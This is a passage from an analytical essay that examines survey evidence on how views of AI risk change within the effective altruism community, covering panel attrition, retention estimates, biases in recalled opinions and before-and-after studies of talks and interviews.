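### Engagement and the direction of its effect

Since 2019 respondents have also rated their engagement with effective altruism on a five-level scale. Mild engagement might mean having read a few articles or spent about five hours on the website of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. High engagement means heavy involvement, such as leading a local group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement. Analysts usually combine the top two levels and compare them with everyone else.

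In 2024, engagement was the strongest predictor of people's priorities, ahead of age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year they joined. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk and animal welfare higher than less engaged respondents did, and rated climate change and global poverty lower.

Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022, which would have raised the average rating of AI risk even if nobody changed their mind. The effect was probably small. If highly engaged people rated AI risk a full point higher than others, the increase in their share would have added only 0.11 to the average. Ratings also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents during those years.

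The 2020 data showed the same link between engagement and priorities among people who had joined in the same year, so the link can't simply reflect early cohorts being more engaged. Among people at the same level of engagement, time in the community made comparatively little difference, which counts against the idea that people drift towards AI risk merely by staying in the community. But a single survey can only measure c − t. If each year's recruits arrived 0.05 more concerned about AI than the last, and each year of membership also added 0.05, the two would cancel and tenure would appear to have no effect. The result also doesn't rule out persuasion, because someone could read a great deal and change their mind within six months of joining.

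Readers of the results have disagreed about whether engagement leads people to care more about the long-term future. One thought this was too easy to assume, and knew many people who had lost interest in the movement partly because it had turned away from concrete, short-term benefits. The survey's organisers agreed that such departures could explain part of the pattern, and some people whose interest had faded did give different priorities as a reason. Among the most engaged respondents in 2020, those who had been in the community longer gave less support to near-term causes, which hints that supporters of those causes had been leaving.

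Another objection was to how engagement is measured. The definition of high engagement mentions working at aligned organisations, and commenters pointed out that the movement's career advice and job listings increasingly favour AI safety. Someone who takes an AI safety job can therefore count as highly engaged, while an equally committed person at an ordinary health charity may not. The link between engagement and concern about AI could then come partly from which jobs the movement offers.

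The organisers replied that engagement is not the same as commitment, but that the pattern also appears with other measures. People who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least a tenth of their income were more likely to favour long-term causes over near-term ones. This is a good answer to the complaint about jobs, since people can keep the pledge in any career, but a weaker one to the argument about departures, because the survey would also miss people who took the pledge and later left the movement.

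## The 184 people who answered twice, and those who did not return

Hurford and Barnett matched 184 people who had given the same email address in both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. They compared scrambled ("hashed") versions of the addresses, which let them link each person's two sets of answers without knowing who the person was.

### How the 184 changed their ratings

Between 2015 and 2017, 36 of the 184 people (19.57%) went from rating AI below a near-top priority to rating it near-top or top, and 7 (3.80%) went the other way, a net shift of 29 people towards AI. Over the same period, 24 people (13.04%) moved into the top rating and 13 (7.07%) moved out of it, a net shift of 11.

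Some of this movement will be measurement error, but that should carry about as many people out as in. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, therefore ignores everyone who stayed on the same side of the line and asks how unevenly the others split:

test statistic = (moved in − moved out)² / (moved in + moved out)

For AI as a top or near-top priority, this gives (36 − 7)² / 43, or about 19.6. For AI as the top priority, it gives (24 − 13)² / 37, or about 3.3. If opinion in the group hadn't shifted, a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom would give a value of at least 19.6 about once in 100,000 tries, and at least 3.3 about seven times in 100. So the first shift is very hard to put down to chance, while the second might be due to chance.

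| Cause and cut-off | Moved in | Moved out | Net shift | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, top or near-top | 36 | 7 | +29 | 19.6 |
| AI, top only | 24 | 13 | +11 | 3.3 |
| Global poverty, top or near-top | 9 | 17 | −8 | 2.5 |
| Global poverty, top only | 11 | 35 | −24 | 12.5 |

Poverty shows the reverse pattern, with a clear loss of top ratings but a much less certain loss when near-top ratings are also counted. The number of people giving a near-top rating rose by 18 for AI (29 − 11) and by 16 for poverty (24 − 8). This looks less like a conversion from poverty to AI than like two smaller shifts, with AI rising to near-top for many people and poverty slipping from top to near-top.

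The results for other causes help to rule out the possibility that the 184 people had simply become more generous with high ratings. Politics had a net loss of 13 people, while work on the far future other than AI had a net gain of 14.

Among the 184 people who answered twice, the share rating AI a top or near-top priority rose by 15.8 percentage points in two years. Turnover can't explain this rise, because the same people answered both times. Across the whole survey, the share rose by about 25 points over the seven years after 2017, so changes of mind among people who stay are large enough to matter.

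The cause of the changes is much harder to identify, because there is no comparison group. In March 2016, between the two surveys, the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, and people outside the movement may also have become more interested in AI. *Engagement*, Rethink Priorities' technical supplement to the 2020 survey, points out that a fixed group of potential recruits might come to care more about the long-term future even if they never joined. If such people had also shifted by 15.8 points, membership would have had no effect.

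The panel also misses any change of mind before 2015. Someone who joined in 2011 and became convinced about AI in 2013 appears as a person who never changed. The most serious gap is that all 184 people answered twice, so the panel excludes anyone who came to think the movement had gone wrong about AI and stopped answering its surveys.

### Estimates of how many people leave

Analysts of the 2018 survey used the same matching method to estimate how many people stay. Of the people who identified as effective altruists and gave an email address in 2015, 16% answered with the same address in 2017, and 15% did so in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% used the same address again in 2018. The analysts' summary describes the 16% as a retention rate after four to five years, but the 2015 and 2017 surveys were only two years apart.

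Matching by email counts everyone who changed address, or chose not to give one the second time, as having left, so it understates retention, probably by a lot. If people left at a constant rate and 16% remained after two years, then 40% stayed each year (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and about 6% should have remained after three, but 15% did. Most of the loss therefore seems to have happened at once. This suggests that many people never give the same address twice, though it could also mean that many casual respondents left quickly.

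The analysts' preferred method compares the number of people who answered an early survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by that date. Anyone who answered the early survey must have joined by then, so the method does not require matching respondents across surveys. About 1,500 people answered the 2014 survey, by one count, and 885 respondents in 2018 said they had joined in 2014 or earlier, which gives retention of roughly 60% after four years.

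However, the 885 need not be the same people as the 1,500. Some early members who had skipped the 2014 survey answered in 2018, and they hide departures. Others were still involved but skipped the 2018 survey, and they look like departures. One commenter expected the two errors to cancel roughly. Whether they do depends on how well each survey reached the membership:

estimated retention = true retention × (share of members answering the later survey ÷ share of members answering the earlier one)

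Suppose the movement had 3,000 members in 2014 and half of them answered. The count of 885 would then be consistent with 59% having stayed and half of those answering in 2018, with 39% having stayed and three-quarters answering, or with 89% having stayed and a third answering.

The highest of the analysts' three figures, about 74% retention over five years, comes from Giving What We Can. In 2014 the organisation estimated that 1.7% of its members left each year and another 4.7% "went silent", meaning it had not heard from them for two years. It estimated that 5.8% stopped donating each year, which would leave about 74% still donating after five years (0.942^5 ≈ 0.74). The weak point is the assumption that this rate stays constant, which the analysts thought probably overstates retention. It could instead understate retention if people are most likely to leave soon after joining, because those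 who remain after five years should leave more slowly. Keeping a pledge is also different from staying involved in the movement, since someone can keep giving for decades after losing interest in it.

The estimates differ even more between groups of people. A 2020 review of drop-out rates counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the movement and working on anything it considers high-impact. For one estimate, people who knew the community checked a list of 69 attendees at a 2014 retreat and found that about 10 had dropped out six years later. They included only one of the 24 speakers and none of the 14 staff.

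| Group | Period | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the 2014 EA Survey | 4 years | About 40% |
| Giving What We Can members | 5 years | About 26%, projected from one year |
| 2014 retreat, attendees who were not speakers | 6 years | 20% |
| 2014 retreat, speakers | 6 years | 4% |
| Conference attendees employed in the movement | 1 year | About 5% |

The last row comes from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. In 2021 its staff checked how many people who had engaged with its projects in 2020 had engaged again. Automatic matching, mostly by email, found that 50% to 70% had, depending on the group. The 5% is what remained after staff looked into individual cases.

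Dropout rates depend as much on how leaving is defined as on which group is studied. In an early estimate, a member of the movement listed 16 acquaintances who gave about half their income, or did something equivalent. Five years later, only nine were still doing so, a loss of 44%. But most of the other seven had cut back to about a tenth, and only about two had dropped out completely. None of these rates can be used to estimate how many people leave the AI safety field, and none shows what the people who left thought about AI.

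### What silence can mean

Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, classify attrition by the stage at which a study loses someone. Researchers may fail to locate the person, fail to get a response, or reach them and be refused. The first two are hard to tell apart in practice, since an out-of-date address and an ignored message both result in no reply. Some people also miss one wave and return for the next.

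An answer may be missing from the EA Survey for several reasons. The person may have a new email address or may never have seen the invitation. The organisers told a reader under *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* (2023), which introduced a supplementary survey, that their emails often end up in spam folders. The person may be tired of surveys, or may have left the field because of a new job or a new baby. Or they may have left because they no longer believed in its priorities. Only this last reason would distort the panel in the way that matters most here.

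When the analysts published their retention estimates, one reader suggested that people had stopped filling in the survey without giving up on effective altruism. Another replied that Giving What We Can had found losses of a similar size, even though confirming a pledge takes far less effort than filling in the survey. This is some evidence that people did leave, but nearly three-quarters of Giving What We Can's annual losses were also people who had stopped responding, so much of the same ambiguity remains.

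CEA's check of individual cases gives a better idea of how often silence means departure. It covered 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an organisation in the movement. Automatic matching lost track of 39 of them the following year. Staff then looked them up on LinkedIn and on employers' websites:

- 16 still had the same job.
- 8 were people whom staff personally knew to be involved.
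- 5 had moved to another job in the movement.
- 3 had never been employees in the first place.
- 6 seemed to have left.
- Staff could find nothing about the remaining person.

About one in six of the apparent departures was real. Only 29% of the 129 people had answered the 2020 EA Survey and agreed to share their answers with CEA, although nearly all 129 were still involved a year later. Suppose that of 100 such people, 95 stay and 5 leave, and 29% of those who stay answer a survey. Even if none of those who leave answer, the nonrespondents are about 67 people who stayed and 5 who left, so only 7% of them have left.

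These people were unusually committed, and the proportion who really left must be higher among those who had read a few articles. The result is still a strong warning against assuming that people who don't respond have left. The same problem limits the whole EA Survey as a panel, because Rethink Priorities could follow the average respondent through only 1.3 surveys.

### Leaving because of disagreement over causes

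If people who cared less about AI were more likely to leave the panel, their absence would badly distort its results. The survey has some evidence on this, mostly from people whose interest had faded but who were still willing to answer.

In 2019, 1,934 respondents said how their interest in effective altruism had changed over the past year. It had risen for 43% and fallen for 18%. Among those who explained a fall, the most common reason was being too busy (17.7%), followed by a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's (11.7%). Some of this second group were frustrated that one cause area had come to dominate. These figures suggest that about 2% of respondents had lost interest over causes that year (11.7% of 18%). That is a small share, although the people who felt most strongly may already have left.

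Later surveys found the same complaint. Rethink Priorities reported that in 2020 the two most common negative reasons people gave for low satisfaction were lack of interest in the movement's causes and lack of diversity. In the supplementary survey of December 2023, 22% of those who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction rated cause prioritisation as a very important reason, and 16% said the same of an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future.

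In *EA Survey 2022*, people who prioritized long-term causes, including AI risk, were more satisfied than those who prioritized near-term causes such as global health. If dissatisfied people are more likely to leave, departures would raise the average priority of AI among those who remain.

Interviews suggest the opposite. *Retention in EA Part I Survey Data* reports West's conversations with about 20 people whom CEA staff recommended as knowledgeable about why highly engaged members leave. Eleven mentioned failing to find a way to contribute, seven a big life event and five burnout or mental health. Nine gave reasons in a combined category of cultural fit, interpersonal conflict and disagreement over causes. At a reader's request, West split that category into five mentions of cultural fit, four of conflict and one of disagreement over causes.

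I would expect both results if the two sources describe different people. People who dislike the movement's focus on AI may leave before they become highly engaged, so interviewees asked about committed members would seldom think of them. The 2019 survey offers some support. When the person who left had been very engaged, respondents who knew them were less likely to blame a lack of interest in the ideas and more likely to blame bad experiences or life changes. Both sources are limited, because West's interviewees mostly described other people's reasons and nobody in the survey had fully left.

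Rethink Priorities recognised the same limit when it asked people in 2020 how influences such as local groups or online forums had affected their likelihood of staying engaged. For every influence, fewer than 15% of those who had encountered it said it had made them less likely to stay. The analysts noted that people driven away by an influence would probably not have taken the survey.

### Working with missing answers

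Better contact records can prevent some of the losses. Wagner and colleagues describe studies that collect several forms of contact information, ask for updates between waves and ask participants to name a relative or friend who can help find them. In the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American panel of older people, participants who had named such a contact had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher than those who had not in 2018, and 28.1 points higher in 2022. It's unclear how much the contacts helped, since people who are willing to name one may be more cooperative anyway. Organisers can also recruit new people to replace lost ones, but that doesn't recover the missing answers.

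**Weighting by the probability of response** uses first-wave data to estimate each first-wave respondent's probability of answering again. Researchers then weight each returner by one divided by that probability, so returners from groups that rarely come back count more.

Suppose 1,000 people answer the first wave, 400 of them highly engaged and 600 less so. Half of the highly engaged return (200 people), and their support for AI has risen by 20 points. A sixth of the less engaged return (100 people), and their support has risen by 5 points. The unweighted average rise among returners is 15 points. Counting each highly engaged returner twice and each less engaged returner six times gives a weighted average of 11 points.

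The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who return have changed as much as those who don't. In the example, the 500 less engaged people who did not return might have become 5 points less favourable to AI, which could be why they left. The true average change would then be a rise of 6 points, and weighting by people's first answers could not reveal it. The 2015 EA Survey also predates the question on engagement, so analysts would have to use other characteristics, such as the year people joined, how they first heard of the movement and how they rated each cause.

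Worst-case bounds show how far the result could move if everyone who didn't return had changed their answer in the direction that would alter it most, so they make no assumption about what the missing people actually think. Calculating them requires the number of people who could have returned, which is smaller than the number who took the survey because only people who gave an email address could be matched. If the 184 are the 16% in the retention analysis, about 1,150 people could have returned (184 / 0.16), or between 1,115 and 1,190 allowing for rounding, which leaves about 966 without a second answer.

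Only people who rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2015 could leave that group, and only the others could join it. Suppose 30% of the 966 were in the group in 2015. Then 290 could have left and 676 could have joined.

- If all 290 moved out and nobody moved in, the net shift for the 1,150 is 29 − 290 = −261 people, a fall of 23 points.
- If all 676 moved in and nobody moved out, it is 29 + 676 = +705 people, a rise of 61 points.

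The 30% is invented, but the range would be 84 points wide with any other figure, because 84% of the people are missing. A net shift away from AI of just 3% among the 966 who did not return would cancel the observed 29-person gain.

Researchers can narrow the range by adding assumptions one at a time. If the missing people, taken together, did not move away from AI and did not move towards it more than the returners did, the rise would be between 2.5 points (29 / 1,150) and 15.8 points. But someone who suspects selective exit would reject the first of these assumptions.

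Another approach is to assume the worst only about people who really left, and to assume that those who changed their email address or skipped the survey had opinions like the returners'. If 10% of the 966 missing people left, and all of them had rated AI highly in 2015 and then turned against it, the overall rise would still be 6 points. At about 16%, the rise disappears. The 60% retention estimate, spread evenly over four years, implies that closer to 27% left. So a rise isn't guaranteed even under this approach, although it's hard to believe that everyone who left had started out as a supporter of AI work.

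Outside records of employment can show how many of the people who did not respond have left the field. CEA's staff checked 39 people by hand, and a study of AI safety researchers could do something similar with staff pages and professional profiles. This method assumes that a person's job shows whether they are still in the field, which is reasonable for employees but a poor assumption for students, donors and people who work independently. Employment records also don't show what people who changed jobs now think.

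Researchers can measure selective exit without people's new opinions, though, because that part of the gap depends only on their first answers and on who has left. Rethink Priorities proposed testing for it with the survey alone, by checking whether people who expressed more concern for the long-term future in one year were more likely to reappear in later years. It also suggested tracking the size of cohorts who joined in the same year from different sources. If the Giving What We Can cohort shrank from survey to survey while the LessWrong cohort did not, this would suggest that people with less interest in the long-term future were dropping out. Both tests assume that people who disappear from the survey have left the movement, which CEA's figures give good reason to doubt.

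Even with perfect records, there may be too few leavers to draw firm conclusions. CEA calculated that detecting a doubling of annual departures, from 5% to 10%, would take a sample of 185 people. At the lower rate, a group of that size loses about nine people a year. If their baseline p(doom) answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for those nine would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. A study could easily miss a 10-point difference between leavers and stayers, as in the hypothetical example at the start, until it had several years of departures.

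## Asking people what they used to think

Researchers who can't wait years for a second wave, or who expect to lose most respondents before it, can survey people once and ask what they used to think. The 2019 EA Survey asked respondents whether their top cause had been different when they first became involved and, if so, what it was.

### What people recalled in 2019

Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, reports that 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they had changed cause. Of the 784 who named their original cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 11% from climate change. Dullaghan measured current cause with a separate question that made everyone pick one broad area. Just over half of the switchers picked the long-term future, which included extinction risk.

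These answers give a rough idea of how many supporters of the long-term future arrived with that priority. About 830 respondents picked it, and 55% of them said they had changed cause since joining. So roughly 455 recalled arriving with a different priority and 375 with the same one. Of those who picked global poverty, 84% had never changed. If everyone remembered correctly, about half of the support for the long-term future would come from people who changed their minds after joining. The true share would be somewhat lower, because someone who moved from AI to pandemics counts as having changed but may have cared about the long-term future throughout.

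Highly engaged people were more likely than less engaged people to report having switched. Dullaghan describes them as 1.9 times more likely to have switched, but the figure comes from a logistic regression, so it probably refers to odds. It's unclear whether engagement or switching came first, as with the link between engagement and priorities. Highly engaged people may also just be better at remembering how they changed their minds, or more used to talking about it.

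The question also reached only people still in the community. Someone who arrived caring about poverty, kept that view and left in 2017 was not counted among those who never switched. If such people left more often than others, the 42% is too high.

### Using recalled switching to detect departures

Rethink Priorities' analysts suggested using these answers to detect selective exit. They would estimate from recall how many supporters of near-term causes switch over time, then predict how many such supporters each entry cohort should still contain if nobody had left. If later surveys found fewer, that would suggest that supporters of near-term causes were dropping out. The analysts warned of many complexities, one of which is that recalled switching rates already reflect who left.

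Suppose 200 people join in 2018, half of them favouring near-term causes and half long-term ones. Over two years, 20 of the near-term supporters switch, and 30 of the other 80 near-term supporters leave. Nobody else switches or leaves. Of the 170 who remain, 50 (29%) favour near-term causes. If nobody had left, the figure would have been 80 out of 200 (40%), so departures lowered it by about 11 points.

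An analyst who surveys the 170 will find 70 people who recall starting with near-term causes. Of these, 20 say they switched, so the recalled switching rate is 29%, although only 20% of the original 100 switched. Applying 29% to the original cohort gives a prediction of 36%. The shortfall is about 6 points, so the method misses about two-fifths of the effect even with perfect recall.

The method also assumes that people switch at the same rate in every period and each survey reaches the same kinds of people. Memory errors could distort the result even more. Suppose nobody leaves, so the true figure is 40%, but only half of the 20 switchers remember switching. The analyst would predict 45% and conclude that near-term supporters had been leaving. If 30 people said they had switched when only 20 had, the analyst would predict 35% and conclude that supporters of long-term causes had been leaving.

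### Memories checked against earlier answers

Political scientists have measured errors in people's memories of their own past views by comparing what they recall with what they said at the time. Gregory Markus published one of the best-known comparisons in 1986, using a panel that began in 1965 with 1,669 American high-school seniors and their parents. Interviewers asked both generations about issues such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982, when they also asked people to recall their 1973 positions. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises Markus's finding that views were fairly stable, but people thought they had been even more stable.

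Lowenthal and Loewenstein found the same tendency over only two months. They interviewed 219 Pennsylvania voters in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. Voters rated welfare reform, the importance of the environment and the two main presidential candidates from 0 to 100. About half of the ratings moved by at least 10 points, yet between 75% and 89% of voters, depending on the topic, said they had not changed. On welfare reform, voters whose rating had moved were no more likely to say they had changed (17%) than voters whose rating had not (20%).

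Some of those voters may have been right, since a shift from 70 to 80 can be measurement error. But people also misremember simpler things, such as which party they supported. *Reconstructing Past Partisanship* (Niemi, Katz and Newman, 1979) used a national panel interviewed in 1972, 1974 and 1976. Among people whose accounts were clear enough to compare, 22.4% had moved among Democrat, Republican and independent from 1972 to 1976, but only 3.6% recalled moving. More than half of the whole panel gave inconsistent accounts of their past loyalties from one interview to the next.

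According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein's summary of the published study, 91% of people who had changed party said they hadn't, as did 96% of people who really hadn't. At these rates, if 22 of 100 people had changed, about two of them would report it, and about three of the other 78 would wrongly report a change. So most of the people who said they had changed would not have, at least according to the record. If the 2019 cause question had similar error rates, its list of switchers would be nearly useless. I expect it did better, because a change of cause often comes with new work or donations, but nobody seems to have tested it.

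In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people recall an old opinion by starting from their present one and adjusting it according to a theory of how they are likely to have changed. People usually assume that opinions stay the same unless there is a clear reason for them to change, so they miss gradual shifts. Other theories can make people overestimate how much they have changed. For example, many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, which may lead older people to remember themselves as more progressive than they were. Markus's data fit this idea, because parents recalled more change in their own views than their children recalled in theirs, although the two generations had not differed significantly in how much they changed.

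### Memories of risk

Studies of perceived risk come closer to p(doom). In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked a national sample of 973 Americans for the probability of each of eight events in the next 12 months, such as being injured in a terrorist attack (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). They followed up in late 2002. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (2005) reports that people's judgements had changed in line with their experiences, but that people did not recognise the changes.

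People who try to recall their old p(doom) may show something like hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected what later happened. In one experiment that Blank reviews, people learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then remembered their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they had been. Nobody knows yet whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but people have seen how quickly chatbots improved. A researcher who expected slow progress in 2018 and gave a p(doom) of 5% may now remember expecting fast progress, and so recall giving 15%.

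Researchers need a record of people's earlier answers to measure such an error. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Hindsight-Choice Bias in Combating Terrorism*, found that more than half of their respondents said their estimates of terrorism risk had not risen after the attacks of September 2001. They counted this as hindsight bias because such an attack should have raised anyone's estimate. That inference is reasonable, but they had no earlier answers to check it against, and a few respondents may already have been very worried.

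Group loyalties can also affect memory. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues ran four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries for *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*. What people remembered about their perceived risk, trust in institutions and protective behaviour depended strongly on their current views. In Germany, according to Medical Xpress (2023), unvaccinated people with strong feelings about vaccination tended to remember rating their risk lower than they had, while vaccinated people tended to remember rating it higher. Safety researchers and sceptical machine-learning researchers might also misremember their past estimates of AI risk in ways that fit their current views.

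### One change, two accounts

People in AI safety could understate or overstate how much their views have changed. Someone whose risk estimate rose gradually over five years of reading may assume they always believed roughly what they believe now. Someone who left another career for AI safety after reading a book has an obvious reason to think they changed, and may exaggerate how unconcerned they used to be.

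People in the field often have to explain how they got into it, and telling the story may change how they remember it. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* describes evidence that speakers shift their description of a person towards their audience's opinion, and links biased retellings to biased memories. The story of a sceptic who was won over is more persuasive to newcomers than that of someone who was already fairly worried.

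Suppose that outsiders' average p(doom) is 5% and has never changed. A group of members averaged 15% when they joined and averages 25% now, and none of them has left. Selection at entry therefore accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap, and within-person change accounts for the other 10. The table shows what a survey would find if members remembered their original estimates as higher or lower than they were.

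| Source of the baseline | Average at joining | Selection at entry | Within-person change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers recorded at joining | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Members assume they always thought this | 23% | 18 points | 2 points |
| Members tell a conversion story | 8% | 3 points | 17 points |

The first bias makes the field seem to recruit people who were already worried, while the second makes it seem to persuade people who weren't. If half the members had each bias, the average recalled estimate would be 15.5%, which is almost right even though every member's memory is wrong. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that researchers can use recall to identify which members changed their minds.

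A comparison group may not remove the recall error. Suppose people who joined the field and similar people outside it both raised their risk estimates by 5 points after ChatGPT's release. Those who joined have a story about changing their minds, so they recall a rise of 10 points. The others assume they barely changed and recall a rise of 1. Subtracting one from the other gives an apparent 9-point effect of joining, when the true effect is zero.

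### When recall can still help

Recall is more useful when people can check it. A survey could ask respondents to look up an old email, a fellowship application or a dated note before answering, and to say whether they found one. Researchers could then analyse documented and undocumented answers separately. Documents can be biased too, since an applicant to a safety fellowship has a reason to sound worried.

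Researchers can also ask about actions instead of probabilities. People may not know whether their estimate was 5% or 15% in 2017, but they can often establish when they first donated to an AI safety organisation or applied for a job at one. People in the pandemic studies misremembered their protective behaviour too, but single events that leave a record, such as a payment or a contract, should be easier to date and report accurately than habits such as wearing a mask. Actions, like cause ratings, are still an imperfect substitute for p(doom).

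The most direct way to check people's recollections is to put the recall question to people whose earlier answers are on record, such as the EA Survey's matched respondents. Their recorded ratings moved towards AI between 2015 and 2017, the same direction people recalled in 2019. If analysts could link some of the 2019 answers to ratings the same people gave in 2017, they could check each person's recollection for those who joined around then. Surveys taken before a course could serve the same purpose for newer members.

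For a yes-or-no question about change, the check gives two error rates, and researchers can use them to correct the answers of everyone else:

true share who changed = (share reporting change − false-report rate) / (detection rate − false-report rate)

Suppose a check finds that 70% of people who changed their minds report a change (the detection rate), and 10% of people who didn't change their minds also report one (the false-report rate). If 42% of all respondents report a change, the corrected share who changed their minds is (42 − 10) / (70 − 10), or about 53%.

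The correction only works if memory is reasonably good. With the party-identification rates of 9% and 4%, a survey in which 5.1% report a change gives a corrected share of 22%. If 6.1% report one, the corrected share is 42%, so one more person in every hundred reporting a change nearly doubles the estimate. On welfare reform in Pennsylvania, people who had changed were no more likely to say so than people who hadn't, so the formula couldn't estimate the share who had changed.

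The checked group also has to misremember in the same way as everyone else. People with a recorded baseline may remember better because they once had to write a number down. They also answered surveys years apart, which makes them more likely to be among those who stayed.

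## Newcomers surveyed before and after

Applicants for AI safety courses and fellowships already fill in a form. Adding a question about their p(doom) would record it when they apply, so they wouldn't have to remember it years later.

This baseline is the most informative measurement missing from the surveys described so far. Every part of the equation that split the gap between members and outsiders includes the baseline of either all entrants or current members. Without these baselines, researchers know only the total gap and can't calculate selection at entry or compare later answers with earlier ones. They can collect a baseline only once, whereas they can survey current members and outsiders in any year.

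Asking at application has an advantage over asking on the first day, because the form also reaches people whom the organisers turn away. That splits selection at entry into two steps:

entrants' baseline − outsiders' mean
= (applicants' mean − outsiders' mean)
\+ (entrants' baseline − applicants' mean)

Suppose outsiders' estimates average 5%, applicants' 13% and those of the people admitted 15%. Of the ten-point gap between outsiders and those admitted, eight points come from who applied and two from whom the organisers chose. Organisers could change the two points by selecting people differently, but the other eight depend on who finds the subject interesting or alarming enough to apply.

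### Courses, hackathons and a public talk

*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a survey by AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, in which 61 respondents described their plans for after the course. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two planned to seek funding. These answers don't show whether anyone's estimate of the risk changed.

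The post also covers a 2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. The survey asked what information and help people lacked and why they weren't working on AI safety. A former staff member commented that roughly half the respondents probably came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. So although the survey was aimed at people at the edge of the field, it mostly reached people who had already heard the arguments.

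In another comment, the organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of hackathons on AI safety research, offered to privately share anonymised data on participants' attitudes before and after each of the first two events. They also had a survey of 70 people about which arguments had persuaded them. The hackathon data are better suited to a study of joining, because the other survey relies on people's memories of being persuaded.

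Kestin and Soares (2026) published a full before-and-after comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the general AI Impacts question before and after the event, choosing among seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

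Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, taking the midpoint of each range. Twenty-nine people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
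| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Selection had a far larger effect than the event. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was already 34 points above the 16.2% average among machine-learning researchers who answered the same question in 2023, and the event added about 6 points. The comparison with the researchers is rough because Kestin and Soares told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, and because two years of AI progress separate the surveys.

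Attendees who had read a great deal about AI risk arrived with much the same estimates as those who had read a little. This comparison could hide an effect of reading, because everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people who do so knowing almost nothing about the subject may be unusually worried for newcomers.

The study's lack of a comparison group matters less than usual because the event lasted only about an hour, too short for outside news to move many people. Other problems are more serious. Forty of the 129 people who answered beforehand didn't answer afterwards or couldn't be matched, and they may have been the least impressed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher numbers after hearing the case for them, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked the same people again a month later, so the six-point change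 may have faded.

### The interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, then followed up months later. In the interviews, Gates asked whether two arguments seemed valid. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

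Gates recruited the researchers through cold emails that described a study of how AI researchers see their field and didn't mention AI safety. This should have made interest in AI safety less of a factor in who took part. But few people replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly people.

Five to six months later Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to take new action in their work. The 95% response rate is much higher than the 16% of EA Survey respondents whom analysts could match after two years. The share of all 97 interviewees who felt a lasting effect would be between 43%, if none of the other 15 did, and 59%, if all of them did.

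The result suggests that an hour's conversation can matter to researchers outside the field, but it does not measure a change in belief.

- The answer has no direction. A researcher who found the arguments weaker than expected, and now worries less, could truthfully answer yes.
- It has no size. A move from 1% to 2% and a move from 5% to 50% both count as one yes.
- The researchers judged for themselves whether they had changed, and people are often wrong about that, as the voters in Pennsylvania were.
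- Gates had conducted the interviews and also sent the follow-up question, so a polite person might have preferred to say yes.

Suppose 51 out of 100 people report a lasting effect, and 30 of them raised their p(doom) by 10 points while the other 21 lowered it by 10. The group's average would rise by less than one point, although about half of the group had changed their minds.

Gates also found that people who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). The self-reports were therefore consistent over several months, but not necessarily accurate, since someone who remembers saying yes in March has a reason to say yes again in August.

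The 15% who took new action are perhaps better evidence, because starting a project or reading a set of papers is easier to verify. None of them had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, so what people do after hearing an argument can differ a good deal from what they say on the day.

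### Does economics make students selfish?

Economists have spent decades on a similar question about their own students, who behave more selfishly than others in many experiments. The courses may make students more selfish, since the standard theory they teach assumes that people act in their own interest, or selfish students may be more likely to choose economics.

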